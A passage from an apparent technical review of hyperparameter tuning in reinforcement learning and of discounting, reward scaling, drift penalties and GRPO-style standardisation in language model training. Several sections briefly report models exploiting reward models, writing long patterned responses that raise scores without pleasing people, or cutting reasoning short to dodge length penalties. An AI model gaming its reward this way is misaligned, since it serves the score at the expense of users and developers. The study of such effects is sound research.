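DEHB found settings that looked excellent on the tuning seeds but did more than four times worse on new seeds. Tuning on three seeds instead of one closed most of this gap for random search but did not help DEHB on this task. Results also varied a lot between repeated searches. With one tuning seed, the standard deviation of DEHB's result on new seeds was 183.

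Papers rarely state which seeds the researchers used for tuning. If researchers score a new method on its tuning seeds and the older method on fresh ones, the new method can appear better for that reason alone. Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of seeds, reporting results on another, and giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget.

### Wrong rankings and hidden failures

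Even with separate seeds, a comparison between tuned agents can easily go wrong. In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, 250 times for every setting, to find out which algorithm was really better. They then simulated 10,000 papers, using only a few of those runs for each and tuning every algorithm separately for each task.

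With three runs per setting, 47 percent of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms incorrectly on Acrobot, and 54 percent did so on Cliff World, a small grid with a dangerous edge. With 30 runs, the error rates were still 22 and 14 percent. The errors almost disappeared only with 100 runs.

One reason is that runs with the same settings can split into two groups. With default settings on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, about 70 percent of DQN's runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250. Hardly any run scored near the average of about 90. A researcher who did only three runs would get low scores on all of them about a third of the time, and would then conclude that the setting never works.

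Patterson and colleagues propose judging each algorithm by a single setting used on all tasks. They run every setting three times on each task, convert the scores to a common scale, and pick the setting with the highest average. They then run only that setting many more times on each task. Three runs are enough to choose a setting because each average combines 18 scores from six tasks. The method produced the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulated papers, but it cannot reliably rank the algorithms on any single task. It took about 1,760 CPU hours, compared with 2,210 for per-task tuning with ten runs.

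A deep Q-learning agent that looked reliable when tuned for each task did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander when it had to use one setting for all six tasks. In some simulated papers, switching to one setting lowered an algorithm's score by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tuning on a few tasks and applying the result to the rest did not solve the problem. Atari researchers have often done this with five of the 57 games. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on two randomly chosen tasks out of six, the ranking of the algorithms varied widely, even with 100 runs per setting. On Lunar Lander, settings chosen on other tasks could easily make DQN worse than random play.

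Uneven tuning has also misled researchers working on Atari games. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe how SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of the game, appeared to beat Rainbow when both had very little training data. Another team then retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, without changing the algorithm, and the retuned agent, DER, beat SimPLe. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues more generally that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its settings than on its mathematical properties. In Omi and colleagues' offline study, tuning changed which of two established algorithms performed better across 49 datasets.

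### When tuning is worth the cost

Tuning an agent for one known task can still make sense. An engineer who needs a controller for a single robot doesn't need settings that also work on another, and tuning may not take many training runs. Eimer and colleagues found that performance usually changed gradually as they moved a setting away from its best value, and that settings had few complicated interactions, which makes good values fairly easy to find. On Acrobot and Pendulum, searches with a budget of ten training runs often matched or beat the best single run from a sweep of 125, although these scores were measured on the same seeds used for tuning.

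Automated search can also beat hand-tuning on harder tasks. Eimer and colleagues tested this on three games from the Procgen benchmark, using an agent that its creators had tuned with 810 runs. With at most 64 runs, the search method DEHB found settings that had an average rank of 1.0 over the three games on new seeds, against 1.3 for the hand-tuned settings. DEHB also ranked ahead of the hand-tuned settings on three Brax robots. Random search with the same budget, however, did worse than the hand-tuned settings on both benchmarks.

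In the offline study, 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset gave most of the improvement that 200 trials gave. Settings caused more variation than seeds in 92 percent of algorithm-dataset combinations, so with a limited budget it makes sense to try more settings before adding seeds. But among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal, so choosing between those settings takes more seeds.

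Trying a few values of γ may be enough to tune it for a single task. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) tried three discount factors on a benchmark with 256 goals. Values of 0.995 and 0.999 gave similar results, and γ = 1 was clearly worse. The tuning runs used different seeds from the main experiments.

Tuning time depends mainly on how long each run takes. Fifty trials with the PPO agents of Adkins and colleagues would take less than half an hour of GPU time, but with DreamerV3 on one Atari game they would take more than a year. Tuning on a physical robot is slower still and can damage the machine. Tuning time also grows with the number of experiments. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) tuned its agents separately for 21 combinations of task and method, with 20 trials each, because the results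 were highly sensitive to both settings and seeds. None of these 420 trials varied γ, which stayed at 0.99.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as the best setting. For DQN on Cartpole, Patterson and colleagues found that a learning rate of about 0.001 gave the highest best-case score, 0.002 the highest average, and 0.008 the best protection against complete failure. Someone who will train many agents and keep one should choose 0.001, while someone who can train only once should prefer 0.008.

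If tuning on the new task is impossible, settings tuned on many earlier tasks are a better choice than a library's defaults. Omi and colleagues took the best 10 percent of trials on each earlier task and used the median value of each setting. They tested six algorithms this way on 25 environments not used to choose the values. On a scale where 1 is the performance of the policy that produced the data, the library defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and full tuning 0.93. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of tuning with no trials on the new task, but finding them required up to 200 trials for each algorithm on each earlier dataset.

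## Training language models: no discount and standardised rewards

The most visible use of reinforcement learning today is training language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers rarely tune the discount factor because they almost always set γ = 1. The reward scale still matters, mostly because the reward is weighed against a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

### One reward at the end of a long text

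A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. An episode is one response, and the model usually receives a single reward once the response is complete. That reward can come from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer, or from a verifier, a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. A verifier typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

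Discounting would leave the early tokens of a long response with almost no credit for a correct answer. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away is multiplied by about 0.00004, and even at γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 tokens away is multiplied by about 0.00005. Discounting is also unnecessary, because a length limit guarantees that every response ends.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, without a discount on responses of up to 1,000 tokens, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic made the same choice in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Training without a discount is still common, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

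Setting γ = 1 does not fully solve the problem for PPO, because its advantage estimate adds up later TD errors with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per token, and λ is often 0.95. With these values, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6 percent. The final reward therefore affects the advantage estimates of early tokens mainly through the critic's predictions, which may be poor. Yang and colleagues describe a remedy, VC-PPO, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change and calculates advantages separately for the actor and the critic.

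### Reward size against the drift penalty

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that pursues its scores too far can produce responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward R:

R − β · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. If another reward model gives scores c times larger, the penalty counts only 1/c as much relative to the reward, just as SAC's entropy bonus does when the rewards grow. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.05 higher, the best policy at β = 0.02 gives that answer 92 percent of the time.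 If the gap between the scores doubles, the share rises to 99.3 percent, and β has to double to restore the original behaviour.

PPO's usual standardisation of the advantages doesn't help here, because the reward already contains the penalty by then and the division shrinks both alike.

In practice, training stops long before the model reaches this best policy, under which a score gap of 1 point at β = 0.02 would imply odds of e⁵⁰ to 1. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) notes that the right β depends on both the scale of the rewards and when training stops. It used 0.02 for a reward model trained on human judgements and 0.002 for one trained on simulated judgements. For InstructGPT, values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. Anthropic trained its assistant with 0.001.

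The evidence on how much the output range matters is mixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that reward models can have very different output ranges, but that its PPO runs were quite robust to these differences. It lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for its larger reward models, reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit. So β also depends on the quality of the reward model, and scale alone cannot explain the different values in these papers.

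Some early work adjusted β automatically, much as SAC adjusts its temperature. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) sets a target amount of drift, raises β when the model drifts more than that and lowers it when the model drifts less. Each update changes β by at most 4 percent, so correcting a β that is ten times too small takes about 59 updates. SAC's users kept their automatic method, but most language model developers went back to a fixed weight, according to *VinePPO* (2024).

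### Reward normalisation in 2023 and now

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested whether PPO techniques from games and robotics work on a language model with 7 billion parameters. With plain PPO, the reward rose steadily, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses to be better. The model had come to write long responses that followed the same patterns.

Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference, although the same kind of scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated robots. The experiments then subtracted the average reward as well, and clipped the result:

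clip((R − mean)/standard deviation, −δ, δ)

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, standardising turns a score of 6 into 1, and a limit of δ = 0.3 then cuts it to 0.3. Clipping made training steadier for a while, but at δ = 0.3 the model's drift and the other warning signs kept rising, which suggested that a longer run would fail in the same way. Looser limits raised rewards but not human ratings, so the reward was no guide to the best δ.

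Only a penalty on drift or on the policy's entropy kept training stable for long. The paper recommends the drift penalty, with a weight β of 0.05. Its final recipe normalises and clips the rewards before subtracting the penalty, so β is measured against the spread of the rewards rather than the reward model's own units.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses a simpler version. Before training, it runs the starting model on all the prompts, measures the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, and uses these to normalise the rewards throughout the run. It can then compare different reward models at the same two penalty weights, 0.01 and 0.02.

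When a verifier supplies the reward, much of this becomes unnecessary. *VinePPO* does not rescale its rewards of 0 and 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the drift penalty, because a rule that checks the answer is no less accurate when the model's style changes. The reward scale then no longer has to be balanced against a penalty.

### Group standardisation without a critic

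Learning a critic for a large language model is expensive. Yang and colleagues cite ReMax, which removed it, halved GPU memory use and doubled training speed compared with PPO, with no loss in performance. The best-known method without a critic is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

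(Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO has no critic, which removes several of the problems described for other agents. No network has to predict values in the thousands, and no training target contains the agent's own earlier prediction. Because GRPO standardises rewards, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO adds the drift penalty to the loss after this step, so β weights the penalty against the advantages in the same way when the reward model's output range changes.

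If a reward model gives eight responses nearly identical scores, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies differences that may be only noise. DreamerV3 guards against this with a lower bound on its divisor, but the GRPO code in Lambert's book adds only 0.0001 to the divisor, which does little more than prevent division by zero.

Group standardisation creates a new problem by changing how much each question counts. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight responses with rewards of 0 and 1.

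| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Advantages without the division (correct, wrong) | Advantages in GRPO (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.88, −0.13 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50, −0.50 | 1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.13, −0.88 | 0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages for the evenly split question and triples them for the lopsided ones. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight relative to those in between. PPO normally standardises over a whole batch, which scales the advantages for every question by the same factor.

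*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what GRPO maximises. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, training without dividing by the standard deviation raises the average of p. With the division and large groups, it raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, so going from 1 to 2 percent on a question counts about four times as much as going from 50 to 51 percent. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every question, but they weight improvements differently before that point.

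Despite this bias, evenly contested questions still produce the largest updates, other things being equal, although *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the formula as nearly ignoring them. The largest single advantages come from lopsided groups, but the update for a whole question is proportional to √(p(1−p)), which is greatest at p = ½. An evenly split group moves the model about 1.5 times as much as a group split 7 to 1, if right and wrong answers differ by the same amount in both groups. Without the division, the ratio is 2.3.

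Small groups also give inaccurate advantages on very hard and very easy questions. For a question that the model answers correctly 1 percent of the time, a correct answer is 9.9 standard deviations above average, but in a group of eight it gets an advantage of only about 2.65. At 99 percent, a correct answer should get 0.10 but gets 0.38 when the group contains one wrong answer. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error without removing it. Most groups on such questions contain only right or only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them.

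Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It also drops the division by response length, which gave each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 100-token answer. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and maintained accuracy.

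Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) removed only that division when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express its uncertainty accurately, and the model's score rose by 0.06 on average across tasks. This result covers only one model and one kind of task. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) defends the division because it preserves a reliable learning signal when rewards are rare.

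Dropping the division also makes the size of the advantages depend on the units of the reward again, so a developer who uses a reward model and a drift penalty has to set β for that reward model. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because they use neither a reward model nor a drift penalty. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* subtracts the group mean but divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch.

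### Discounting to shorten the reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which costs time and computation. A discount factor below 1 makes a correct answer worth less the longer the model takes to reach it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies this to GRPO. If a response contains K reasoning tokens, its reward is

γᴷ · (reward for a correct answer) + (reward for correct formatting)

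At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.95 after 500 reasoning tokens and 0.90 after 1,000. Every token in the response still receives the same advantage, whereas ordinary discounting would give early tokens less credit than late ones.

The table gives half of the paper's twelve comparisons. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other tests contain harder mathematics.

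| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

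Responses became 13 to 43 percent shorter in all twelve comparisons, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The gain on AIME 2025 is weak evidence of better reasoning, since the test has only 30 questions. The main experiments compare discounting only with ordinary GRPO, so Dr. GRPO at γ = 1 might achieve some of the same reduction in length.

Because rewards are standardised within each group, moving γ closer to 1 hardly weakens the pressure to be brief on questions the model always gets right. Suppose all eight responses are correct and equally well formatted, four with 500 reasoning tokens and four with 1,000. At γ = 1, their advantages are all zero. At γ = 0.9999, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.90, and standardising turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those of right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. At γ = 0.99999, the advantages are still close to ±1.

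The paper warns that a model under this pressure can collapse, stopping early and losing its ability to reason. To slow the change, the training method penalises drift from a recent copy of the model. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered the GSM8K score by 0.5 to 1 point, partly because the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers. In a sweep with a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy.

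*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each type of reward its own discount factor in PPO. A low discount factor suited the repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the repeated tokens, but using one for the correctness reward hurt performance and made the model abandon promising approaches too quickly. *SHAPE* (2026) varies the discount factor with response length. It improved accuracy while using about 30 percent fewer tokens, but excessive penalties made its model cut the reasoning short.

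Instead of discounting, training can subtract a fixed penalty for each token. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* treats a small penalty as equivalent to discounting, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may stop early just to avoid the penalty. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length under discounting, but a per-token penalty gives long wrong answers a lower reward than short ones, so a model that is unlikely to answer correctly gets the most reward by stopping immediately.

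A γ below 1 also has to be tuned. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* tried several values for each model and dataset and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy, kept the one that gave the shortest responses. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) chose 0.98 for PPO, which gives an effective horizon of only 50 tokens. With that value, its Gemma 2 model scored 88.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 87.1 percent at γ = 1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.
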